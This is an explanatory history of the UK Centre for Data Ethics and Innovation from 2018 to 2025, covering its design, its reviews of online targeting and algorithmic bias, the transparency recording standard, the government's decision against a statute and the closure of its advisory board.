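# The UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2018 to 2025, and the turn to the AI Safety Institute

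## What was the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and what was it promised?

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was a British government body that advised ministers on how to govern the use of data and artificial intelligence. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) launched it in 2018, and ministers promised to make it independent by Act of Parliament, but no such Act was passed. The Centre carried out two large reviews for the government, one on online targeting (the use of data about people to choose which posts, videos, search results and adverts they see) and one on algorithmic bias (a systematic skew in algorithm-assisted decisions that leads to unfair outcomes). The terms of its advisory board ended in September 2023, according to a minister's answer in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*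 (2023). In February 2024 the government renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, and in January 2025 it split the Unit up within its new parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). By then ministers had put their main effort into a more technical body, the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a government taskforce on advanced AI in November 2023.

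### Where the idea came from

Several organisations asked for something like the Centre before any minister did. The Royal Statistical Society (RSS) had campaigned for a Council for Data Ethics since 2016, and the innovation foundation Nesta proposed a "machine intelligence commission" in February 2016. The fullest case came in June 2017 from two national academies, the Royal Society for the sciences and the British Academy for the humanities and social sciences. *Data management and use* (Leyser and Richardson, 2017), by the co-chairs of the academies' joint project, called for a set of high-level principles to shape all data governance and a new body to steward the whole field.

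The British Academy and Royal Society thought that existing institutions covered most of the ground but worked separately, so that nobody was responsible for conflicts between individual and collective interests that fell outside each institution's remit. The Royal Society's *New governance needed for data use in 21st century* (2017) proposed that the new body should watch over existing institutions without replacing them. The Information Commissioner's Office would continue to enforce data protection law as before. A year later, the academies restated that they had wanted the new body to be independent of industry, civil society, academia and government, close enough to decisions to shape them, and long-lived enough to earn trust.

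On the page introducing its *Data Governance* project, the British Academy cited Britain's handling of in vitro fertilisation as a precedent. After the birth of the first test-tube baby, an inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock examined the social and ethical questions and recommended a permanent authority. Parliament created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority by an Act of 1990. The academy praised the authority for its "independent, authoritative and trusted advice".

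That description leaves out most of what the authority does as a regulator. Clinics need its licence to offer IVF, laboratories need one to do research on human embryos, and it inspects both. The authority also followed an inquiry and then a statute, whereas the government set up the Centre first and put off the statute. The government never planned to give the Centre licensing powers.

The academies did not object to that last point. Their 2018 response listed the fertility authority among the bodies to learn from, but they thought regulatory powers might make organisations wary of talking to the Centre. They suggested that, if experience showed a need, other regulators could instead have a legal duty to consult the Centre and take account of its recommendations. The terms of reference the government adopted contained no such duty.

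The political commitment began with the 2017 general election. *The Conservative and Unionist Party Manifesto 2017*, issued under Theresa May, promised an "expert Data Use and Ethics Commission" to advise regulators and Parliament, with the stated aim of preventing abuse. It cited embryology as a field in which Britain had led the world by regulating early. *A first look at the Manifestos*, by the medical privacy campaign medConfidential, warned that organisations often use such advisers as a rubber stamp or ignore them altogether, and that everything would depend on the details.

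When Baroness Harding asked about the commission in the Lords on 10 July 2017, Lord Ashton, a DCMS minister, replied that the government had not yet settled its structure, function or remit and was considering the academies' report (Hansard, 2017). By the time of the UK government's *Autumn Budget 2017* (2017) that November, the commission had become a Centre, with "Innovation" in its name. In the Budget, the Treasury described it as a "world-first advisory body" that would work with government, regulators and industry "to lay the foundations for AI adoption", and said that AI could bring gains of up to £2,300 a year per household by 2030. The description no longer mentioned the abuse of data or Parliament, one of the two audiences in the manifesto. Construction Management, a trade magazine, reported an allocation of £9 million.

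The Nuffield Foundation, a research funder and supporter of the academies, said in its *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017) that the academies' recommendation had partly led to the announcement.

### The design of 2018

DCMS opened a twelve-week consultation in June 2018 and published its reply on 20 November, after receiving more than 100 responses. The UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018) proposed three functions for the Centre, and all three remained in the final terms of reference.

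- **Analyse and anticipate.** The Centre would commission research, consult the public and regulators, watch for new technologies, and look for gaps in the rules as well as barriers to ethical innovation.
- **Agree and articulate best practice.** It would work with companies and public bodies on standards, codes of conduct and ways of sharing data.
- **Advise on the need for action.** It would recommend policy and legislation to ministers, and help regulators understand new uses of data.

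The Centre could not make rules, investigate complaints or fine anybody. DCMS reasoned that the UK already had a strong network of regulators, so any new powers should normally go to them.

The terms also required the Centre to balance ethical uses of data against innovative ones, and to consider the economic effects of its recommendations, including the UK's appeal to investors in data-driven technology. It could still recommend strict rules, but its advice had to address investors' concerns, which a pure ethics committee could have left to the Treasury.

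The government said it had made only limited changes after the consultation, but two of them narrowed the Centre's role. Under the draft terms, the Centre might have set high-level ethical principles for the use of data and AI, and the government expected it to report regularly to Parliament on whether regulation was adequate. The final terms, in the UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), omit both. The first of the academies' two requests had been for principles.

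### A committee inside a department

The Centre's independence depended heavily on its legal form. An expert committee is a group of outside advisers whom a minister appoints, with no legal existence apart from the department. An arm's-length body is a public body that the government funds but does not run day to day. A statutory body is one whose existence, duties and powers are set out in an Act of Parliament, so ministers cannot end or redirect it on their own. In June 2018 DCMS suggested that the Centre might one day be both statutory and at arm's length. That would have required separate approval within government for a new arm's-length body, as well as time in Parliament for the Act.

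The interim Centre was an expert committee. The UK government described it as an advisory committee of DCMS, staffed by the department's civil servants. The chair answered to the Secretary of State for the Centre's performance and had to agree its work programme with them every year, so a minister could block work on an awkward subject before it began. DCMS promised that the Centre would work independently and said it would help it find its own voice, but this depended on ministers' restraint. The Centre fell short of the academies' first test, independence from government, from the start.

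The Centre had no statutory basis, but *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched after Government publishes response* (2018), a Society for Computers and Law news item of 21 November, described it as already "on a statutory footing".

What the Centre did have was a strong board. Its chair, Roger Taylor, had co-founded the healthcare data company Dr Foster and also chaired Ofqual, the exams regulator. The first members included:

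- the fertility scientist Lord Winston
- Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher of information
- Dame Patricia Hodgson, a former chair of the communications regulator Ofcom
- the machine-learning researcher Adrian Weller
- Edwina Dunn, founder of the customer-data company Dunnhumby
- Kriti Sharma, who ran AI at the software company Sage
- Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford

Croft and another member, Baroness Rock, also sat on the Lords committee on AI.

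The government created two other AI bodies at about the same time. The AI Council, a committee of experts from industry and academia, was meant to promote the sector's growth. The Office for AI, a unit of civil servants, served as the council's secretariat and coordinated AI policy across departments.

### What the critics said

Most respondents to the consultation liked the plan, but it drew opposing objections. Some businesses thought the proposals focused too much on ethics and too little on innovation and the needs of firms of different sizes. The UK government answered that ethics and innovation supported each other, because clearer ethical guidelines would give companies the confidence to innovate.

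Charities, campaign groups and academics had the opposite worry. They doubted that the Centre could challenge unethical practice while it kept close links with industry. The government agreed that the Centre should be mindful of conflicts of interest, particularly over data sharing, and said that bringing different views together to find solutions was exactly the Centre's job. This was a weak reply, because bringing parties together does not help much when one of them needs to stop what it is doing. The final terms of reference contained no new safeguard against conflicts of interest.

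A third group thought the field was already crowded, and a few respondents thought existing law was enough. The government answered that the Centre would connect the work of other institutions and act as the authoritative source of advice on governing data and AI. It asked the Centre to publish a strategy by spring 2019 explaining how it would work with those institutions, including the AI Council and the Office for AI. MPs repeated the complaint about crowding in the Commons on launch day. According to Hansard's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), the Labour MP Liam Byrne counted 13 regulators and advisers with some oversight of the internet, including the Centre, and the Conservative Philip Hollobone asked which quango the minister would abolish to make room for it.

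Other respondents pointed out that the three functions made a very broad programme for a new body with a modest budget. The government accepted that the Centre would have to choose between projects, and set three criteria: how valuable a project was, why the Centre rather than another body should do it, and how urgent it was. The government had already chosen the first two projects in the 2018 Budget.

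### The promises

By the end of November 2018 ministers had made a number of commitments, some much firmer than others.

- **A statute.** The government "remains committed" to a statutory footing after the Centre's initial phase, it wrote, subject to approvals and parliamentary time. It gave no date.
- **Perhaps a power to request information.** DCMS raised the idea in June that the Centre might need a legal power to request evidence from businesses, regulators and government departments. This was only a possibility, and DCMS expected that any major new power would need further legislation.
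- **A reply within six months.** The government would respond to the Centre's substantive recommendations by that deadline. The June plan had offered a response once a year.
- **An annual report.** The Centre would report to the Secretary of State on its recommendations and progress, and the Secretary of State would lay the report before Parliament.
- **A wider assessment.** At the end of its first phase the Centre would publish an overview of data use and its governance, including what the government had done about its recommendations.
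- **Openness.** The Centre's reports would be public, and so, where practical, would its board meetings.

The six-month deadline and the annual report are the easiest commitments to check, because each specifies who had to do what and by when. The promised statute mattered more, but it was the least specific of the firm commitments.

Byrne told the Commons that the new Centre lacked "any statutory basis for either its independence or its focus". Margot James, the minister for digital, replied that the Centre would spend its first year or so advising the government and leading public debate, and that legislation would follow as soon as there was parliamentary time. She said ministers intended it to be "totally independent of the Government in due course", and that she believed it would become the world-leading authority they wanted only on that basis. Later in the same session Daniel Zeichner,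 another Labour MP, asked whether the Centre would be accountable to the government or to Parliament. Time was short, so the Speaker allowed James one answer to Zeichner's three questions, and she spoke about company law.

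## What did its two main reviews recommend, and what came of them?

While the Centre waited for its statute, it worked on its first two projects, a review of online targeting, published in February 2020, and a review of algorithmic bias, published that November. The second review recommended requiring public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use, and this became working government policy. The influence of the other recommendations is harder to trace.

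### How targeting works

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Online targeting* (2020) covered personalised adverts and the recommendation systems that rank posts, videos and search results. Both work in the same way. A platform observes what a person clicks on, watches and buys, and compares this with the behaviour of similar people to predict how the person will respond to each item it could show. It shows the items most likely to produce the response the company wants, such as a click or a longer visit, then uses the person's actual response to inform its next prediction.

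To make the prediction, the system can look for items that resemble the person's earlier choices, or for items that similar people chose. Some platforms combine the two methods. Advertisers can use the same measures of similarity. A shop can upload its customer list to Facebook and ask for "lookalikes", for example the 1% of users who most resemble its customers.

The loop also makes money, because good recommendations keep people on a platform for longer, which gives the company more chances to show adverts and more data for targeting them. According to the companies' own figures, recommendations led to 35% of purchases on Amazon and 70% of views on YouTube.

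The Centre argued that targeting affects how much harm a piece of content can do. A conspiracy video poses a much larger risk when a platform shows it to the millions of people most likely to engage with it, and lines up similar videos beside it, than when ten people see it. The Centre therefore wanted a regulator to look at how platforms distribute content, because rules about individual posts would miss this.

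### The evidence on targeting

David Beer of York University led a summary of existing research for the review. The Centre also ran an open call for evidence, interviewed platforms, examined the powers of eight regulators and had the polling company Ipsos MORI study public opinion. Ipsos MORI's *Public Attitudes Towards Online Targeting* (2020) reports on a public dialogue with 147 people in the summer of 2019, followed by an online survey of about 2,200 adults aged 16 to 75 in December 2019 and January 2020.

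Participants in the dialogue mostly liked personalisation. When the organisers asked them to design their own online services, every group included some. They grew more worried as they learned more about it, and even those who called themselves data savvy said its scale shocked them. Six of the 147 participants described close relatives who had gradually taken up extreme views about anorexia or conspiracy theories, which the participants blamed at least partly on recommendations. Many participants at first wanted to ban harmful content, but support fell once they discussed who would decide what counted as harmful. Most ended up preferring that platforms make it less prominent.

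In the survey, 61% wanted an independent regulator to oversee targeting and 17% preferred to leave it to industry. Only 36% felt they had meaningful control over what platforms showed them. Computer Weekly's *Social media targeting algorithms need regulation, says CDEI* reported that 29% trusted platforms to target them responsibly, while Ipsos MORI's figure for social media companies was 28%. Approval depended heavily on who was targeting and why. While 82% would accept the NHS targeting people to encourage a flu jab, only 19% would accept a gambling company targeting likely gamblers.

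The 61% figure is good evidence that people did not want companies to regulate themselves, but weaker evidence for any particular set of rules, because the survey respondents had not been through the dialogue. Only 7% of respondents expected platforms to use information about who users interact with.

The Centre's study of the eight regulators found gaps between them. The Information Commissioner's Office could act on the misuse of personal data, but had no remit to judge whether a recommendation was harmful. The Electoral Commission could not make platforms disclose how political adverts were targeted, and could fine no more than £20,000. The Advertising Standards Authority, which the advertising industry funds, relied on platforms to hand over information voluntarily.

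The Centre described the evidence as contested on whether platforms' recommendations damaged mental health or polarised opinion. It said the major platforms held much of the data needed to settle the question, so outsiders could not test it properly.

### What the Centre wanted done about it

The Centre wanted the online harms regulator that the government was already planning to have new duties and powers. It did not propose to ban or restrict any kind of targeting.

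- **A systemic code of practice.** Platforms would have to assess the risks of their targeting systems, document their decisions and explain how the systems worked. The code would set principles for these processes and leave individual posts alone.
- **Adverts as well as posts.** The government's plans covered content that users upload. The Centre wanted the same regime to cover commercial and political advertising.
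- **Outside audits.** The regulator could order a platform to give independent experts secure access to its data, to check whether it was following the code.
- **Access for researchers.** The regulator could also order access for independent academics, where they needed the data for research of significant public importance.
- **Public advert archives.** Platforms would have to keep open archives of political adverts, adverts for jobs, credit and housing, and adverts for age-restricted products.

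Researcher access mattered most to the Centre's argument. The Centre had proposed a cautious regime because the evidence of harm was incomplete, and it expected the regulator to add stricter requirements as the evidence improved. Without access to the platforms' data, researchers might never be able to provide better evidence.

### The review of algorithmic bias

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020) looked at significant decisions about individuals in four sectors. Use of algorithmic tools in recruitment was growing fast, but employers lacked clear guidance on avoiding discrimination. Financial firms had the most experience and the clearest regulation. In policing, the Centre found very few tools in use and no single body with the power and resources to take charge of them. Local councils were starting to use predictive tools,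 often with poor data, and risked high error rates for small minority groups.

The subject became front-page news before the Centre finished its review. The government had cancelled the summer's exams because of the pandemic, and Ofqual, the exams regulator that Taylor also chaired, used an algorithm to adjust the grades teachers had proposed. After protests in August 2020, the government dropped the adjusted grades.

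The Centre polled the public before the dispute and again in October. Awareness that algorithms support decisions about people rose from 57% to 62%. Among those who were aware, the share who objected in principle to a "fair and accurate" algorithm helping to make decisions about them rose from 19% to 23%. The Centre concluded that attitudes had not changed dramatically. But the question assumed that the algorithm was fair and accurate, which the students had disputed in their own case.

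The Centre mainly argued that organisations should judge the whole decision process, not just the algorithm. An employer could use an unbiased screening tool and still discriminate at interview. A biased tool might also improve on the people it replaced, and the Centre thought the evidence did not yet show whether algorithms or humans carried the greater risk. It cited a Court of Appeal ruling against South Wales Police over live facial recognition. The court had no evidence that the software was biased, but found that the force had broken its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to check.

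The Centre saw no need yet for a specialised regulator or new primary legislation, because the Equality Act already forbids discriminatory decisions, however an organisation reaches them. It wanted clearer guidance on existing law and better enforcement first, and said that legislation might be necessary if those failed. Enforcement was the weak point. The Centre itself found that some regulators lacked the necessary skills, and people who do not know that an algorithm influenced a decision are unlikely to complain about it.

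Recommendation 16 partly addressed that problem. The Centre asked the government to require transparency from all public sector organisations that use algorithms with "a significant influence on significant decisions affecting individuals". These organisations would have to publish how they decided to use the algorithm, what type it was, how it fitted into the overall decision, and what they had done to ensure fair treatment. The Centre suggested a project to define the duty more precisely and pilot it. It wanted the duty to be mandatory because individual departments found it hard to be the first to publish this information.

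### The government's reply

The government had promised to respond to substantive recommendations within six months. Oliver Dowden, the Secretary of State at DCMS, wrote to Taylor on 1 July 2021, about seventeen months after the targeting review and seven after the bias review. In his *Letter from Secretary of State to Roger Taylor* (2021), Dowden thanked the departing chair and attached an appendix on each review. He mentioned no earlier formal reply, though he listed several policy papers from 2020 and 2021 that addressed some of the same issues. The government called the appendices "updates" and did not answer the recommendations one by one, so it could leave some unanswered without explicitly rejecting them.

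The government adopted much of the basic structure recommended in the targeting review. According to *Appendix B* (2021), the draft Online Safety Bill would make Ofcom, the communications regulator, responsible for codes of practice that focused on companies' systems and processes. Companies would have to consider how their algorithms contributed to harm, and could face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of global turnover, whichever was higher. Ofcom could also order a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert. The Centre had suggested using this model from financial regulation for audits.

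The government weakened several other proposals:

- Ofcom would decide how to organise its codes, so there might be no specific code on targeting.
- Ofcom would report on researchers' access to data and could publish guidance, but the government did not offer it a power to order access.
- Platforms should keep publishing as much data as possible about political adverts, but the government proposed no legal duty to maintain archives. It did not respond on adverts for jobs, credit, housing or age-restricted products.
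- The Centre had asked for a code on targeting by public bodies. The government pointed to its general guidance on automated decisions.

The government left advertising out of the bill and passed the question to a separate Online Advertising Programme. This was a large omission, since personalised adverts were half of the review's subject.

The bill changed before it became the Online Safety Act 2023. Ministers added duties on the largest services to tackle fraudulent adverts, but the Act does not regulate the targeting of adverts in general. They also dropped the proposed duties on legal content that is harmful to adults, the category in which the Centre had placed radicalisation, disinformation and polarisation. The 2023 Act gave researchers no right to platform data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to make regulations requiring platforms to give researchers information,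 but researchers gain no access under this power until ministers use it.

The Centre can take only limited credit for the online safety regime. Dowden wrote that its work had helped to "significantly inform" policy. According to the more modest wording in the appendix, the Centre's evidence had informed policy development "taking place in parallel to the review". The government had proposed a duty of care and an independent regulator in a 2019 White Paper, before the review came out. The Centre also acknowledged that the Carnegie UK Trust and a French government team had already argued for regulating platforms' systems.

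Ministers mostly declined the requests that went furthest beyond their existing plans, including those on advertising, compulsory researcher access and statutory archives. The skilled-person report may be an exception, but the government did not say where it got the idea. The Centre's most likely contribution was to strengthen the case within government for treating recommendation algorithms as part of the problem.

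The reply to the bias review was also uneven. In *Appendix A* (2021), the government said that the state's central purchasing body had introduced data ethics requirements for AI suppliers, close to what the Centre had requested. Other responses were narrower than the recommendations. The Centre wanted guidance on how the Equality Act applied to any organisation using algorithms, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission was preparing guidance only for public authorities and private bodies carrying out public functions, which left out most employers and banks. The Centre also wanted national guidance for councils on all significant decisions about individuals, but the government offered the guidance on children's social care that the Centre was already writing.

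The government did not respond to the Centre's recommendation that the Home Office settle which national policing bodies were responsible for data analytics. It also did not respond to the request to open the Office for National Statistics' secure research service to more organisations that wanted to test for bias.

In response to Recommendation 16, the government promised to develop and pilot transparency measures later that year. This was a reasonable first step, since the Centre had asked for a pilot, but the government did not commit to a mandatory duty afterwards.

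### Recommendation 16 in practice

The government began the pilot in November 2021, when it launched the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template for public bodies to publish how and why they use an algorithmic tool. The Centre worked on it with the Central Digital and Data Office, which was then the Cabinet Office unit in charge of government technology.

The Centre has a much stronger claim to credit here. It commissioned public research for the standard, BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, and the government described the work as a way of moving the recommendation forward. The Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* also traces the policy to the bias review. The think tank Policy Connect said in *Government introduces first draft algorithmic transparency standard* that it had made the same recommendation with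 an all-party parliamentary group and had raised it at the Centre's roundtables. But the Centre also helped to design and test the standard.

The original record had two tiers, according to Government Transformation's *Algorithmic transparency promotes public trust around AI*. The first briefly explained to the general public how and why the organisation used the tool. The second gave the technical specification and more detail on how decisions were made. Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published* reported that published records also cover a model's training data, its underlying technology and how staff manage the risks. Suppliers must provide enough information for a record, but commercial sensitivity can justify leaving some of it out.

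Use of the standard was voluntary for public bodies at first. In 2023 a member of the Lords asked whether the government had considered a statutory duty, and the government replied that the standard was still evolving, according to the parliamentary record republished by Parallel Parliament. On 6 February 2024 the government announced that all central departments would have to use the standard, though it did not legislate. The following month, the Responsible Tech Adoption Unit, as the Centre was now called, announced a new public repository for the records and a revised template in *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024).

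The requirement clearly increased the number of records published. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records by May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous twelve months. Only about six were added in the first two and a half years, and most of that period came before the requirement. The Centre had been right that departments would not disclose their use of algorithms in large numbers without central pressure.

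By early 2026 the total had reached 125, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* says that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified as of March that year. The service, now responsible for the standard, calls this a "full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. That description is too generous, because the exercise missed any tool that departments had failed to identify or had introduced after March, and it excluded the public bodies attached to departments.

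The government also has no complete list of its AI tools. In a written answer in February 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), DSIT minister Ian Murray said there was no single mandatory system for counting every tool in use. The ATRS is meant to cover only tools that significantly influence public decisions or deal directly with the public. But without a fuller list, outsiders cannot tell how many of those tools are missing a record. Ministers have also given inconsistent totals for the records themselves, citing "over 70" in July 2025, in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), and "over 36" that November, in another answer on Parallel Parliament.

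The duty is also narrower than the Centre wanted. Recommendation 16 covered the whole public sector, but the requirement covers only central departments and those arm's-length bodies that provide public or frontline services or deal directly with the public. Other public authorities, including councils and police forces, are encouraged but not required to publish records, although local government and policing were two of the four sectors in the bias review.

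The government enforces the policy through its controls on digital spending. Murray explained that before a team receives funds for a relevant tool, it must commit to publishing a record. This gives the policy some force, but it depends on a promise to publish later and offers less leverage over tools that departments have already paid for. Murray confirmed that the duty is a policy mandate, not a legal requirement, so ministers could withdraw it without asking Parliament.

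It is still unclear whether the records have increased public trust. The Government Digital Service says it evaluated this in March 2026, but its account gives no findings. In the Centre's earlier public research, BritainThinks found that people wanted the information to be available but thought that experts, such as journalists and researchers, would examine it for them. BritainThinks expected the records to improve public understanding and trust only slightly.

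## Why did the Centre never get a statute, and how did it end?

The Centre that produced the reviews and the transparency standard had no statute, so ministers could redirect or close it without asking Parliament. For nearly three years the government said it intended to give the Centre a statute, but in September 2021 it decided against doing so.

### Waiting for a bill

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee questioned Roger Taylor, the Centre's chair, on 5 February 2019 (transcript in *Work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2019). Taylor said there was little legislative time available and that he hoped to address the statute early in 2020, but could not promise it. When Vicky Ford, a Conservative MP, asked what difference a statute would make, he said he did not think it would make "the blindest bit of difference", because the board would act independently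 anyway. He agreed that it was right in principle to secure an advisory body's independence in law, but he wanted first to find out what powers and budget the Centre needed.

Darren Jones, a Labour MP, had already tried and failed to put the Centre on a statutory footing through the Data Protection Bill. He asked what Taylor could do if the Department for Work and Pensions refused to cooperate with an inquiry. Taylor replied that he could only say that it had refused. He thought the Centre might eventually ask for a power to request information but should test its model first. The Centre's £2.5 million budget for the next year came through DCMS.

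Taylor told Ford that until there was a statute, the board's independence would depend on "the behaviour of the individuals". That was a fair description of his own board, but ministers appointed its members and could replace them when their terms ended, as they did in 2021.

The board soon wanted to get a statute faster. According to the CDEI's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* (2019), staff were researching how to do this by June. That month the board discussed a draft paper on smart speakers as a possible example of why the Centre needed powers to get information from companies. At another meeting that year, it noted that the Online Harms Bill might provide the statute.

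In July the board discussed a statute for the Centre with Erika Lewis, a DCMS official. The CDEI minutes show that members preferred to have the Centre included in a bill soon rather than wait for a later one. Lewis said the department would need a detailed proposal on the Centre's remit, responsibilities and powers, and recommended that the Centre take legal advice.

DCMS would not find a bill for the Centre until it knew which powers the Centre needed, but Taylor had told MPs that the Centre should find this out by working without statutory powers. The board agreed that the Centre should meanwhile strengthen the case for a statute by showing its impact.

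By February 2020 Taylor was arguing more strongly for a statute. Policy Connect's *Future direction Centre Data Ethics and Innovation* (2020) reports that he stressed the importance of a statutory footing at a meeting in Parliament and said it would allow the Centre to inquire into various subjects. In the same month the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards, endorsed the plan for an independent statutory body but said the government should first clarify the Centre's purpose.

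### A different job

The government published its National Data Strategy in September 2020 and consulted on it. In the consultation, it proposed that the Centre should monitor AI, work in partnership with other organisations and test possible interventions, and asked whether statutory status would help, according to DCMS's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report* (2021).

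In November DCMS officials discussed the strategy with the board. Members pointed out that it generally left out the concept of "ethics", according to the CDEI's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* (2020). Staff told them that DCMS and the Centre would bring in consultants to clarify the Centre's role.

The consultants presented their first findings in January 2021. They noted the proposed move towards "responsible innovation" and putting policy into practice, and suggested that the Centre would have more impact if it covered fewer topics. A survey had found that stakeholders thought the Centre did good work but were unsure of its status and role. The *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* (2021) record that some board members still argued for a statutory body, perhaps answerable to Parliament, because it would have permanence and authority. At the same meeting, the Centre's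 executive director reminded the board that its members' terms would end in May and that DCMS was in charge of appointing a new board.

John Whittingdale, the minister for media and data, announced on 10 September 2021 that the government was not planning a statute for the Centre "at this time". In the statement, which the government made in both Houses, he gave the Centre "the primary role of operationalising government's data and AI policy" and said its status as an expert committee was "adequate" for that job. The Centre would also no longer have to report to Parliament separately from DCMS, which ended the arrangement for an annual report that ministers had promised in 2018.

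This was a large change in the Centre's work. The two reviews had ended in published recommendations that the government had agreed to answer. In a partnership project, the Centre advised an organisation that wanted to use data or AI and helped it design and test safeguards, and no minister had to reply to the advice.

In an early project with Bristol City Council, for example, staff drafted a report on how the council could continue its digital transformation with stronger ethical oversight of data. The board asked for firmer recommendations before the council saw the draft. Board members also discussed whether working with a partner meant endorsing everything the partner was trying to do, and thought the Centre should be prepared to advise stopping a project.

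After September 2021 this sort of work became the Centre's main business. Whittingdale listed pilots in local government, transport, online safety, recruitment and social care. When the new board first met in October, one of the Centre's three priorities was AI assurance, or checking that an AI system works as claimed. The CDEI minutes describe plans for a roadmap towards common standards and a market of firms to do the checking. Julia Lopez, who had succeeded Whittingdale as minister, told the board members they could help with difficult questions about data sharing.

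The trade association techUK welcomed the new board, whose members included executives from VMware, Twitter and Visa. Steven Croft and Robert Winston had left. Taylor had described both men to MPs as people "whom the public would rightly trust".

The new board also had less authority. In July 2019 the original board had signed off the interim reports of both reviews before publication. Under the revised terms in the CDEI's *Advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), the board was no longer responsible for final sign-off. Members were to lend their expertise to projects, help build partnerships and raise the Centre's profile. Disputes that members and staff could not settle went to a senior DCMS official.

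### Why ministers decided against a statute

A shortage of legislative time plausibly explains the lack of a statute in 2019, when Brexit dominated Parliament, but not in 2021. In May 2021 the government published a draft Online Safety Bill, the successor to the Online Harms Bill that the board had identified two years earlier, and could have proposed adding the Centre to it. Whittingdale did not mention a shortage of time in his statement.

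A former senior official at the Centre blamed political turnover. In The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, the official said that the Centre's purpose had become much less clear to government by its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, and that ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing". This helps to explain why no minister pushed a bill through in the early years and why the Centre had little protection later. It does not explain the decision itself, because Oliver Dowden was Secretary of State throughout the consultation, the consultants' project and the September announcement. He had met the board in January 2021 and praised its work.

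Whittingdale's explanation was that a "robust internal review" had shown a need for more active support for responsible innovation. This fits the evidence best, though DCMS had already proposed the more practical role in its 2020 consultation, before the consultants reported. Whittingdale said he had listened to the public's views in that consultation, but he did not say what respondents thought about a statute.

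His conclusion follows if one accepts the Centre's new job, because a team that carries out ministers' policy has little need of legal protection from them. But the academies, the standards committee and the first board had wanted a statute for a body that gave independent advice, and the government had made that a much smaller part of the Centre's work. Ministers first changed the job and then judged the Centre's legal status against the new one. This was easier because the Centre's purpose was unresolved, and its supporters had never agreed on which powers a bill should give it.

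Taylor also chaired Ofqual, which became a further embarrassment after the 2020 exam grades dispute. Byline Times' *Exams Watchdog Boss Flouted Concerns on Algorithm Bias Raised in his Own Report* (2020) compared Ofqual's algorithm with the Centre's interim report on bias. The Centre had warned about "biases in underlying datasets", and the algorithm relied on schools' past results, which favoured private schools. The Institute for the Future of Work, a research organisation, said closer work between departments would have revealed obvious obstacles or conflicts, including Taylor's dual role.

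Taylor told MPs in 2019 that Ofqual took one or two days of his week and that its chief regulator was comfortable with the arrangement. He left Ofqual in December 2020. Booth (2021) reported in *Ex Ofqual chair gross miscalculation caused 2020 exams fiasco* that Taylor later called the episode a "gross miscalculation" about what was an acceptable way to treat people.

The dispute may have made it harder for the Centre to speak with authority on algorithms, but there is no good evidence that it stopped the Centre from getting a statute. Neither the board's minutes for November 2020 and January 2021 nor Whittingdale's statement mentions the exams. Six months before the dispute, the standards committee had asked for clarity about the Centre's purpose.

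### The end of the board

Edwina Dunn, who took over from Taylor as interim chair, left in early 2023. In *Edwina Dunn reflections from the CDEI Advisory Board*, Dunn (2023) described the Centre's shift from policy reviews to being "a key part of DCMS" as an achievement. Later that year the Centre moved to the newly created DSIT. The former official contrasted this move with the early assumption that the Centre would leave government or become an arm's-length body. But the move changed less than this contrast suggests, because the Centre had always been part of a department.

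Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, became the next interim chair. In March 2023 he was due to introduce "a new year" for the board, according to the CDEI's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Agenda* (2023). The board met for the last time on 5 September. Whittingdale, again a minister, attended and thanked the members.

The CDEI's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* (2023) show that members worried about how the department would continue to support the Centre among its competing AI priorities. They also worried that the rush of work on the AI Safety Summit and the Frontier AI Taskforce would leave too few people to work on algorithmic transparency. By then, the Centre's staff were leading work on the government's response to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models.

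The board closed on 9 September 2023. The government made no announcement. It added a note to the board's webpage without sending an alert to subscribers, and the news came out when The Record reported it later that month.

Lawrence told The Record that he had "strong suspicions" about the closure and that "there was no conversation with me" beforehand. He was complaining that nobody had consulted him about the decision, since he knew of it by the September meeting, which he opened by noting that it was the board's last. Another member, speaking anonymously, had assumed that the board would continue, but officials told members in about August that it would not. The same member said the board's range of backgrounds had helped give the Centre its independence. In Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board* (2023), a former member said that there was "certainly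 an option for the board to continue", but that the Centre's staff had always taken its advice seriously.

DSIT replied that it had appointed the board for a fixed term and was now drawing on a broader group of experts from across the department, "beyond a formal board structure". It said former members could still contribute.

Both accounts are partly right. The government had announced the new board on 10 September 2021, so the board closed after almost exactly two years, the standard term for members. The Record's headline that the government had sacked the board was therefore too strong. But the terms of reference also allowed a one-year extension, and DSIT could have appointed new members, as DCMS had done in 2021, instead of abolishing the board.

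The change also made the Centre's outside advice harder to see. The board's members had come through the public appointments process, and the government published their interests and summaries of their meetings. DSIT mentioned no such arrangements for the wider pool. When Croft asked about the board in the Lords that October, the minister, Viscount Camrose, said the Centre would use expertise "from across the Department", according to Church in Parliament, but did not mention outside advisers.

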